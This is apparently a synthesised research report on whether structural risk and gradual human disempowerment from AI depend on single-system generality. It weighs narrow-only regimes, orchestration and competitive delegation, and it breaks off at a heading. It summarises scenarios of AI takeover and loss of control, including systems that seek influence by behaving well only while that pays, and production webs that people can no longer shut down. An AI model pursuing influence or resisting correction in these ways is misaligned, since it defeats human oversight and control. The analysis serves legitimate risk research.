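# Does structural and gradual-disempowerment risk from AI depend on generality?

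## What are structural risk and gradual disempowerment, and what would a narrow-only regime allow?

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from incentives and interactions among many actors and systems, not from a single misuse or malfunction. One possible outcome is gradual disempowerment, a slow and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states. Researchers developed both ideas alongside more familiar worries, such as a terrorist using a model to design a weapon or a powerful system escaping its operators.

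One proposed answer to AI risk is to forbid general AI and allow only narrow systems, which are built for one bounded domain, such as chess or protein structure. A narrow system may be far better than any person within its domain. Whether such a rule would also reduce structural risk depends partly on what "general" means, because people use the word in two senses. Single-system generality is the breadth of tasks that one AI system can do or quickly learn to do. Coverage is the share of the tasks people now do that all deployed AI systems together can do. A rule can keep single-system generality very low while coverage continues to rise.

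### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019 most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that someone used AI unethically, in the clearest cases out of malice, for example to fake a video. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines, punishment and more careful engineering.

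Their main illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the interlocking schedules of the European railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if the interpretation is right, a technology contributed to a catastrophe while it worked as intended and nobody misused it.

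A less malicious user or a more patient engineer would greatly reduce the chance of a typical misuse or accident, but changing a single actor leaves structural risk roughly the same because others face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, and that situation can also shape how people build AI. For example, better data collection might let a state track an enemy's missiles and submarines. If the enemy's government fears for its ability to retaliate, it has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. Competition and job pressure may have influenced the design of the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake,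 but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and the new chief executive was reportedly considering cuts to their unit.

The Uber crash can also be described as an accident, so the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, treats structure as a perspective on any risk, and warns that it then makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Published probability estimates face this problem. However, the post does identify some cases in which competent, well-meaning people gradually hand control to ever more advanced systems because they cannot otherwise stay competitive.

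Neither account includes generality in its definition. A railway timetable is a very narrow technology, and software can track submarines without being able to do anything else. We therefore cannot tell from the definitions alone whether structural risk needs general AI.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Writers on AI risk often judge the worst outcomes by whether they amount to existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential for desirable development. Extinction is one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity (roughly, the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature), reaches it in an irremediably flawed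 form, or reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, uses a simpler list of extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why existential catastrophe should not be defined as extinction alone, because analysts worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes in which people survive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. She also points out that people living shortly after such a takeover cannot be certain that it is permanent, so if the definition requires an actual loss of most of the future's value, they cannot know for sure whether an existential catastrophe has occurred.

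According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people could lose any meaningful say in the direction of civilisation while remaining numerous and prosperous. The paper sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost their influence, and they must have no realistic means of ever restoring it. The paper expresses influence on a notional scale from 0 to 1, but a low value describes only one point in time. A population with very little influence that could still win it back does not meet the second condition.

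Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life of any species that originates on Earth, and Greaves accepts that a successor, even an artificial one, need not be a catastrophe if it has the qualities that make human life valuable. Ord also leaves room for successors to *Homo sapiens*, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* Calling gradual disempowerment an existential catastrophe therefore requires the further premise that a future people can no longer steer would be drastically worse than one they can. Most writers on the subject accept that premise.

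### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The standard statement of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply the word to institutions as well as to AI. They make six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, broadly produce outcomes that people want. This alignment is neither automatic nor inherent.
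2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways: explicitly, through acts such as voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of control, and outcomes may drift away from what they want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people did and widen the gap.
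5. The systems depend on each other, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in others. A company can turn economic power into favourable regulation, for instance, and regulation into more economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

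Implicit alignment comes from institutions' reliance on people, and the paper suggests that it is hard to notice because nobody has seen the world without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and labour has received around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. People can spend because they earn wages, and they earn wages because somebody needs their work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the security services, some of whom may refuse an order. Culture has had a similar limit, because ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. Explicit control also depends partly on this reliance, since a strike, for example, works only while the employer needs the strikers.

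The argument holds even if no AI system seeks power. Each system may do what its operator asks, while firms and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that do not. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. Suppose a state taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens then depend on the state for their living, but it no longer needs their work to raise revenue.

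"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of the outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today and may still vote, but their share of influence keeps shrinking. Politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. The paper compares the cultural effect to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose arts are in some ways more vibrant than ever but who remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, for example because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because people live under rules that no human can follow without a machine's help.

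Gradual disempowerment may begin before AI replaces anybody. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, predicts that people will at first compete with teams of humans and assistants. If these teams outcompete human-only teams because they are more efficient, but their work reflects different values, important work could drift away from human values while a person remains nominally in charge.

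Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in the argument makes matters worse and none holds the process back. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so major social conflict is likely to redirect the process before it runs its course. This criticism is fair of the six claims but less fair of the whole paper. *Gradual Disempowerment* also discusses mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms, but predicts that such limits will mostly be stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. A worldwide ban on general AI would itself be the kind of resistance Jedlička has in mind, on a very large scale, so assuming that one is in force already assumes a good deal of collective action.

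The third claim involves generality. Kulveit and colleagues observe that earlier machines automated particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex roles. AI might outperform people across nearly all cognitive domains, leaving them few roles to move into. In the terms used above, this is a claim about coverage, and it would hold whether one system replaced people or ten thousand systems did so together. By contrast, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps the steps by which AI could cause disasters, begins its model of gradual loss of control with "AIs with general capabilities" as the hazard. The model continues with the displacement of human labour and ends with the loss of human autonomy. Whether many narrow systems could start the same process is an open question, and much of the case for a ban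 depends on the answer.

### Generality, skill and autonomy

Single-system generality is also easy to confuse with skill, meaning how well a system performs its tasks, and with autonomy, meaning how far it acts without human direction. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold is skilled at predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, but it isn't general.

| System | Single-system generality | Skill | Autonomy |
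|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very low | Far above any person | Low: it chooses moves and does nothing outside the game |
| AlphaFold | Very low | Above human experts | Low: a scientist decides what to do with the prediction |
| General assistant | High | Uneven, in many fields at expert level or above | Anything from answering questions to long unsupervised projects |

Coverage has no column because it is a property of all deployed systems taken together. A world with only the chess engine and AlphaFold would have coverage close to zero, despite their superhuman skill. If developers added separate narrow systems for tax returns, X-rays, freight schedules, and so on across occupations, coverage would rise even though each system remained narrow.

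The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the most detailed proposal to restrict general AI along these lines in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He reads the letters of AGI, usually short for "artificial general intelligence", as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers the danger greatest when all three are high. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex actions in the real world without significant oversight. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks it was not specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

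Aguirre would regulate a system according to how many of the three properties it has. A system with one might need a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low) before deployment. The developer of a system with two would have to register it before training, and obtain both an approved safety case and independent audits before deployment. A system with all three would need approval before training, as well as guarantees of control that he thinks nobody can currently give for a superhuman general system. He would prohibit any model that used more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use, until states agreed to lift this cap on computing power.

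Within these limits, Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI", meaning AI that remains a controllable tool for people and does not become their rival or replacement. People stay centrally involved and make the key decisions. If a system acts autonomously, its developers must guarantee limits on what it can do, and must quantify the probability of failure and justify that number. *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on this subject, also accepts some general systems. These include highly capable "oracles" that only answer questions, general systems at human level, and composite systems that are highly general and capable even though no component comes close to AGI. Tool AI is therefore a looser standard than a narrow-only rule, and it may be less stable. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that an extremely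 general and capable system may be hard to keep passive.

### Two versions of the regime

A narrow-only regime is an enforced rule that permits narrow AI systems and forbids general ones. Proposals differ in how much they would allow, so this report considers a strict version and a loose one.

The strict version uses Aguirre's definition of "narrow" for legal liability. It permits only systems with a fixed and quite limited scope, designed and trained for specific tasks. It does not limit skill or autonomy within the domain, so it would allow a self-driving lorry or a superhuman trading program. It bans general systems, even weak or passive ones. It also bans automated orchestration, meaning software that chooses, combines and directs several systems to reach a goal that spans domains. People may combine narrow systems, but they must do the directing themselves.

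The loose version corresponds to Tool AI and is not strictly narrow-only, since it allows some general systems. It permits everything the strict version permits, as well as composites under human oversight and general systems that are passive, that stay below expert level, or whose makers can guarantee control over them. It forbids systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high skill without such a guarantee.

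Neither version limits the number of narrow systems or the share of human work they cover together.

Both would face hard cases at the boundary between narrow and general systems. Some people call language models narrow because developers train them only to predict words. Aguirre disagrees, because predicting text well requires many different abilities and he thinks systems should be judged by what they can do, whatever their training objective. Yet he counts MuZero, a DeepMind system known for mastering board and video games, as general and AlphaFold as not. Driving is also hard to classify, because it looks like a single task but a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it safely. Much would depend on how broadly regulators defined a domain, since a rule that accepted "office work" as a single domain would forbid very little.

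Either version would also take existing products off the market. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, general-purpose assistants were already widely used, and companies had begun turning them into agents that carry out tasks for the user. Such agents are now widely deployed. The strict version would remove both the assistants and the agents. The loose version would allow most passive assistants but ban the most capable agents, which meet or nearly meet all three of Aguirre's criteria.

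Four mechanisms could produce structural catastrophe, and each may or may not need general AI. In competitive delegation, people hand decisions to AI because rivals who do so gain an advantage. Human leverage is the influence people have because institutions need their work, taxes, service or consent, and AI could erode it by removing that need. In correlated failure, many systems fail at once, from a shared cause or because they react to each other. In race-driven escalation, states that compete over military AI slide into a conflict that none of them intended. For each mechanism, we need to estimate the retained fraction, which is the share of the risk that would remain under the strict and loose versions of a narrow-only regime.

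## Can many narrow systems together do what a general system does?

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how general AI would have to be before people lost their influence. They conclude that the loss could occur "without any single transformative advance", through many smaller changes in how institutions work. That seems to fit a world of narrow systems. But they also contrast AI with earlier machines, which automated only "specific narrow tasks", and this contrast seems to require broader AI. If narrow AI systems are like those machines, people should be able to move into other work, as they did before.

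Their example is the calculator. It took over arithmetic, but a person still had to know which sum to do and what the answer meant, whereas AI can increasingly handle both. Choosing the right sum doesn't always require a general system, since a narrow tax program can do it for a tax return. The calculator left work for people because no other machine covered the tasks around it.

In a simplified model in the same paper, the share of tasks that machines cannot yet do falls to zero over a fixed period, and wages collapse shortly before it gets there. The model has no variable for the number of systems doing the work, so its result depends only on the share of tasks that machines can do. However, one of the paper's supporting points does involve the generality of a single system. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to prefer AI partly because they can retrain it rapidly for new tasks. If people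 can move into new tasks faster than developers can build narrow systems for those tasks, the share that machines can do may level off well below 100%.

The same uncertainty appears in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, in which Ze Shen Chin classifies six risks along seven dimensions. Chin describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent (arising from interactions between several parties) and non-linear (driven by feedback loops and cascades). The harm falls mainly on those who take part in the activity, and its source may be human or AI. The text lists competency (whether AI causes harm by succeeding or by failing) and order (whether the harm is direct or a knock-on effect) as "variable", but the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". Chin classifies sudden loss of control, by contrast, as single-agent and linear.

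None of the seven dimensions in Chin's classification measures generality, and the classification does not rule out narrow systems as a cause. Chin's historical precedent is the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which the algorithms only traded. Generality appears only in the pathway model, which starts with a general AI. Chin based that pathway on the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, so it is not independent support.

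### Comprehensive AI Services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case that many bounded systems could add up to general capability. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote it to challenge the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. He calls his alternative Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

He begins with the purpose of AI systems, which is to provide services. A translation system takes in text in one language, returns it in another and stops. It might be far better than any human translator and draw on chemistry, history and psychology to choose the right word, yet still do nothing except translate.

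Drexler then argues that specialisation is useful. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations require largely different knowledge, so companies let different people learn them in parallel, and a coordinator needs only a small part of what each person knows. He finds a similar pattern inside AI models. In one translation network, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "experts", which came to specialise during training without anyone assigning them subjects.

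AI development is a collection of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate AI development too. Some services would then build others by interpreting a request, proposing a design, training and testing the new system, and monitoring it in use. AI technology could improve itself in this way without any one system rewriting its own code.

Drexler imagines a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region. Software sends each request to the nearest suitable service. This routing is technically plausible, since a search method he cites can find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million entries in milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba uses it to recommend products. If a task falls into a gap between regions, it goes to a broader, slower service that builds a new service to fill the gap. Still broader services behind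 that one carry out AI research. Drexler concludes that the arrangement "constitutes general artificial intelligence", although no component has to be a general agent.

If he is right, coverage could approach the full range of human tasks while most individual systems remained narrow. But a strict narrow-only regime would not permit everything in his scheme. A single system's generality includes what it can quickly learn to do, so a service that can produce a new system for any gap is close to general. The software that matches tasks to services and coordinates the results may count as automated orchestration, which the strict version also bans. Even the translator may not qualify as narrow, because a model with so much knowledge of the world could probably do many other things with little adjustment. The strict regime would leave the narrower services, with human developers to fill the gaps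 and human managers to coordinate the work. CAIS is therefore much better evidence about the loose version than about the strict one.

### Would general systems win anyway?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the idea with Drexler at length, accepted an important part of it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He found it plausible that AI services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as they do. He thought this could bring massive social change if it happened across the professions.

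Ngo doubted that services would remain separate, however, because many complex tasks do not divide neatly. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would hold that impression while another did the writing. Engineers who insist on modules whose roles people can understand may also lose to developers who let a network find its own structure. People use the same mental faculties for most tasks, and if many services need similar faculties, it is cheaper to build one system that has them all and learns new tasks quickly.

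These are mostly predictions about which design would win in an open market. Under an enforced ban on general systems, narrow systems would compete only with people, and a clumsy collection of them may still be cheaper than a team of accountants. The point about indivisible tasks is less affected by a ban, because people would keep any task that no combination of narrow systems can do well.

Developments since 2019 have largely supported Ngo on shared faculties. Companies now usually train one large model on very broad data and adapt it to thousands of uses, instead of training a separate model for each task. But the newsletter Import AI (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a group of interacting services. In a recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that systems with several components have become dominant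 and that orchestration is now central. This is compatible with the shift to large general models, because the components are often such models. A strict regime would remove those general models, so the success of today's composite products is weak evidence of what narrow parts could achieve alone.

A different objection concerns the people who connect the systems. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that AI which only advises people will lose out to AI which acts. Part of the argument uses Amdahl's law. If a step takes a fraction *p* of a process's total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed, so the owner has a strong reason to remove the supervisor.

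Gwern also argues that agents should be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also choose which data to learn from and how long to think about a problem. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, adds a weaker argument that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan, that plan may well be to let the AI carry it out.

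But a system can become more autonomous without becoming more general. Gwern's own example of "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as a team, shows this. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the human players mainly chose between moves the program suggested. By about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, and today they do little more than prepare openings. The programs took over nearly all the decisions without learning to do anything besides play chess.

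The pressure towards generality arises where a person has to carry the output of one system to another. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler proposes keeping people at a few important points. Competing AI systems would propose plans, people would choose among them with the help of AI critics, and specialised systems would carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets. This may work well for a decision that a firm makes once a year, but it is harder to sustain if somebody has to connect systems every few minutes. Ngo expected firms to remove even a chief executive who could no longer improve on one AI's advice or another's work. He reports that Drexler agreed that the resulting consolidation would be dangerous.

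### What a set of narrow systems lacks

Suppose regulators do enforce the strict version. A general system can often apply what it learned in one field to another, but a narrow system for reading X-rays cannot help when a hospital starts using a new kind of scan. Developers have to collect data and train a replacement, and people have to do the new work in the meantime. In a fast-changing economy, this delay could keep a good deal of work in human hands, although each task might stay there only briefly.

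The main obstacle to covering rare tasks with narrow systems is cost. If a narrow system costs $300,000 to build, test and license, and each use saves $30 of staff time, the developer needs 10,000 uses to break even. Tax returns easily exceed that number, but a task that comes up 500 times a year nationwide would take twenty years to repay the investment. A general system already exists for other reasons, so trying it on a rare task costs almost nothing. If a narrow system cost only $3,000 to build, the same rare task would repay it in about ten weeks. The rise in coverage under the strict version therefore depends heavily on how cheaply developers can build new narrow systems, and the ban would deprive them of the general coding assistants that now make software cheaper.

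A collection of narrow systems still lacks a way to choose which system to use for a problem, or to weigh a result from one domain against a result from another. Ngo thought that a service able to combine modules for arbitrary new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor long plans. It would then have many of the features that a narrow-only regime is meant to forbid.

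### A firm with twenty narrow systems

Consider a furniture manufacturer with 200 employees that buys twenty narrow systems under the strict regime.

| Part of the firm | Narrow systems | Decisions left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Demand forecasts, prices, advertising placement, sorting of customer messages | Which markets to enter, how to settle an unusual complaint |
| Design and production | Strength tests, cutting plans, robot control, inspection by camera | What to make, whether to stop the line for an unfamiliar fault |
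| Supply | Stock levels, supplier rankings, freight routes, warehouse vehicles | Whether to drop an old supplier, what to do when a source fails |
| Finance | Invoices, tax returns, cash-flow forecasts, credit checks | How much to borrow, whether to invest or pay out profits |
| Staff and upkeep | Rotas, payroll, screening of applicants, machine maintenance | Whom to hire in the end, whom to dismiss, how to bargain over pay |

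Much of this is familiar. Kulveit and colleagues observe that firms already leave some choices in trading, logistics and product recommendation to algorithms, and they expect hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers to follow. If the twenty systems take over 90 per cent of the working hours, the firm needs about 20 of its 200 employees. Coverage within the firm is then 90 per cent, without a general system anywhere in the building. (What the remaining employees could earn depends on how wages behave when some tasks stay human.)

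Suppose a fire closes the sawmill that supplies the firm's birch. The stock system reports enough wood for six weeks. The supplier system ranks other sources of birch, but none can deliver within four months. The strength-testing system could check whether beech would hold, the pricing system could estimate sales at a higher price, and the cash-flow system could show whether the firm can afford new tools, but none will do so until somebody asks. The production manager has to realise that changing the material might solve a supply problem, consult the systems in a sensible order, and decide whether a slightly heavier chair is acceptable.

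Before automation, this might have taken ten working days, eight for analysis and two for discussion. If the narrow systems cut the analysis to almost nothing, the discussion still takes two days, so the firm responds at most five times faster (Amdahl's law). Software that could also do the manager's part might respond within the hour. The people in the right-hand column of the table are therefore important to the firm but also its main source of delay.

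The managers' position is less secure than the table suggests. A software supplier could train a system on thousands of past shortages and sell it as a narrow product for "supply disruption". It would compare materials, check prices and cash, and recommend a response. The seller could argue that this is one bounded domain, and the system would indeed be useless for writing a contract or planning a holiday. Yet it would take over the cross-domain decision that the strict regime meant to leave to the manager. With enough such products, the firm could automate most of its recurring orchestration one problem at a time, leaving its managers only the problems too rare to justify a product.

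### Experiments with orchestrators

Recent experiments suggest that the coordinating program can be quite small. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to direct other models and tools. It has eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. They rewarded it for correct answers, low cost, speed, and following the user's preferences about tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, it scored 37.1 per cent, while GPT-5, then a leading general model, scored 35.1 per cent. It was also 2.5 times as efficient as GPT-5, and it adapted to tools that were not in its training.

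General models have since gone far past both scores. A more serious limitation is that GPT-5 was itself one of the tools. On a test of using software functions, the small model called GPT-5 in about 40 per cent of its steps. The result shows that a small model can coordinate stronger systems, but not that narrow systems would be enough.

Coordinating also seems to be a separate skill from solving problems directly. *Team of Thoughts* (2026) compared seven models as coordinators under fixed budgets. On a mathematics test, a model with 20 billion parameters averaged 80 per cent as coordinator, while one with 235 billion averaged only about 27 per cent. On a programming test, the larger model did slightly better. The best coordinator in one domain may therefore be a poor one in another, which gives some support to the idea of specialised orchestrators.

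A coordinator can also follow deterministic rules instead of deciding freely what to do next. *ORCH* (2026) describes one that merges the analyses of several general models this way. The system answered 14 more of 300 multiple-choice questions correctly than the best single model, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It was also slower and more expensive than a simple vote among the models.

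Copies of the same model seem to gain only modestly from working together. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) tested five models on chess puzzles, programming and mathematics. By "orchestration" they mean calling one model repeatedly, so that it revises its own answer, chooses the best of three attempts or debates with a copy of itself. The largest average gain over a single call with a well-tuned prompt was 4.6 percentage points, and the methods used roughly two to four times as much text as a plain single call. The gains did not grow as the problems became harder. Leins and colleagues also cite two other 2026 studies, in which Tran and Kiela found that one agent matched or beat several kinds of team when both were allowed the same amount of reasoning, and Kim and colleagues found that teams help less once the single agent is capable enough.

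This evidence favours general systems where they are legal, because there is less reason to build a team around single models as they improve. It is weaker evidence about the furniture firm, because copies of one model have the same knowledge and so add little to each other, whereas a strength-testing system and a cash-flow system each supply something the other lacks. All four projects relied on general language models. A direct test would give an orchestrator only narrow tools and compare it with a general model on the work of a whole firm.

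### Would an orchestrating program count as general?

The answer depends on what the program does. In the furniture firm, a fixed link might order more screws whenever the stock system reports a shortage. It makes no choice between systems, and both versions of the regime would allow it. A dispatcher that reads each request and passes it to one of the twenty systems is harder to classify. It only sorts requests, so its own single-system generality is low, but to a user it would look very much like a general assistant. It chooses systems but does not combine or direct them, so the strict ban on orchestration probably wouldn't cover it until someone let it pass one system's answer to the next.

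A planner like the one that Su and colleagues trained clearly falls under the strict ban, because it breaks up a goal, calls a system, reads the result and decides what to do next. It would probably count as general even on its own, because it is a language model that can learn to use unfamiliar tools. Under the loose version, the firm could use it if people oversaw its work or if its maker could guarantee control over it. A highly capable planner that ran the firm without either safeguard would be illegal.

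Limits on computing power would do little to enforce these distinctions. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with eight billion parameters would have to read about 20 quadrillion fragments to reach Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ operations. Models of that size typically read tens of trillions. A rule-based coordinator like *ORCH* needs no large training run of its own. Inspectors would have to examine how firms connect their systems, which is much harder to observe from outside than a large data centre.

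The strict version also needs a definition of human direction. Software could suggest which system the production manager should consult next, fill in the request and wait for a click. The manager would then make every connection personally, as the rule requires, but might contribute nothing to any of them. Gwern describes a similar change in the American drone programme, where the air force struggled to find enough pilots and operational pressure slowly reduced human control to routine approval. If regulators accept the click as human direction, the strict version permits nearly everything that automated orchestration would do, but only as fast as one person can click.

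## Would competition still push people to hand decisions to narrow systems?

The furniture firm's rivals affect whether it keeps a manager who only approves what software suggests. Suppose two firms sell similar chairs, and each uses a narrow system to set prices. Each firm can have a person review every price change or let the system act alone. The table gives invented yearly profits, with firm A's profit first.

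| | B keeps human review | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human review** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **A delegates** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps its reviewer, A earns 12 by delegating and 10 by reviewing. If B delegates, A earns 8 by delegating and 6 by reviewing. A earns 2 more by delegating in either case, and B faces the same choice, so both delegate and earn 8. Both would have earned 10 if neither had delegated. The advantage in speed cancels out once both firms have it, but each still loses earnings to the mistakes a reviewer would have caught. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the same table could describe two trading firms or two armies.

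The firms might escape the trap because they compete every year. Each could keep its reviewer for as long as the other does, and delegate permanently if the other delegates. Let δ be the value today of one unit of next year's profit. Keeping to the arrangement is worth 10/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 12 + 8δ/(1 − δ), so the arrangement holds if δ is at least one half. Most firms value next year's profit more highly than that. However, each firm has to know whether the other really reviews its prices, which is hard to see from outside, and the arrangement is more likely to fail with fifty firms than with two. A regulator could achieve the same result with a fine of more than 2 for delegating.

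These payoffs require only a system that does one job faster or more cheaply than a person can check it, so they do not depend on generality. A ban on general systems would leave both firms with the same choice.

### How many decisions, and whose goals?

Generality matters more for how far delegation can spread. If a firm makes 100 kinds of decision and narrow systems exist for 60 of them, the firm faces the delegation game for those 60, and people keep the other 40 because there is nothing to delegate them to. A general system would bring most of those 40 into the game. It could also take over the choice of goals, such as how much profit to give up for better wages. A narrow pricing system works towards a goal that somebody gave it, so people could lose every pricing decision and still decide what the prices are meant to achieve.

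That remaining control is worth less if people cannot express their goals in a form that the systems can follow. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how this could happen if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend. He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants.

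Machine learning widens this gap because it allows an enormous amount of trial and error. A police force may want less crime, for example, but measure its success by complaints and reported crimes. A system that lowers those numbers may reduce crime at first and later find easier methods, such as suppressing complaints or hiding the force's failures. People can notice this and choose a better measure. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while, until the whole arrangement becomes too complicated for people to repair by reasoning. The repairs then also proceed by trial and error, towards some other goal that is easy to measure.

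Narrow systems are enough for the early part of this scenario, and may even be more prone to it. A developer who builds a system for one bounded task usually trains it on a score for that task, and the system lacks the wider information that would show when the score has become misleading. People could at least ask a general assistant whether fewer complaints really mean less crime. The later part depends more on generality, because it involves correcting the measures of police forces, companies and legislatures together. Under the strict version of the regime, people would do that work, perhaps badly, and no software could take it over.

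In the second half of Christiano's scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence. They behave well while good behaviour earns them more influence, and stop when it no longer does. Behaving this way requires a detailed understanding of the world, which most narrow systems would lack. Christiano adds that the reasoning could be spread across an economy of interacting agents, so the composites that the loose version allows would remain a concern. He also suggests that people may understand and control a system better if its developers do not train it end to end, which is a reason to prefer separate narrow systems.

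### Could production run without people?

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical economy in which competition leads firms to delegate decisions to software. Several companies sell "management assistants", which read a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. One supplier adds a version that does software engineering and can upgrade the management assistant. Firms that insist on human workers go out of business because they cannot match their rivals' prices. The most automated firms also prefer to deal with each other, because firms with human staff take longer to reach agreements.

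Eventually companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing can supply everything the group needs. Critch and Russell call this closed loop a "production web". Most people are richer for a time, and many who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire. But the companies no longer need people to keep producing. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and other resources that people need but machines don't. By then people rely on the companies too heavily to shut them down easily.

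Andrew Critch told this story earlier in a forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one version, firms automate management first. In another, they automate engineering first, and in a third, banks keep up by automating themselves. All three end the same way because competition rewards any step that replaces a slow person with a fast machine. Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process that tends to run its course regardless of who carries out each step.

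Whether the machines are narrow or general matters to this process, because the loop closes only if machines can do nearly all the tasks inside it, including rare repairs, new designs and unfamiliar negotiations. The strict version would forbid the management assistant, which makes decisions across the whole firm. Narrow systems could still drive the mine's lorries, schedule freight and control the building robots, and fixed links could place routine orders between companies. People would still have to draw up unusual contracts and decide what to build next. Even if 95 per cent of the loop were automatic, it would need people for the remaining 5 per cent, and they could in principle refuse to do it.

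The loose version offers less protection because it allows composites under human oversight, and the firms in the story give up that oversight to compete.

If a company's software does what its shareholders want, they could tell it to protect the drinking water. Critch and Russell's story doesn't explain why they don't, whichever kind of system the firms use. One plausible reason is that regular meetings between the board and the software slow a company down, so boards hold fewer of them, even though every board would prefer that all companies kept them. The boards are then in the same position as the two chair makers. But with narrow systems, each board can give up control only over particular kinds of decision and has to keep making the rest.

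Critch and Russell also compare a future AI industry to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate or shut down. Drilling equipment has no generality, so an industry can become hard to control without general technology. But oil companies still need human workers and customers, while a closed production web would not.

### Which systems spread?

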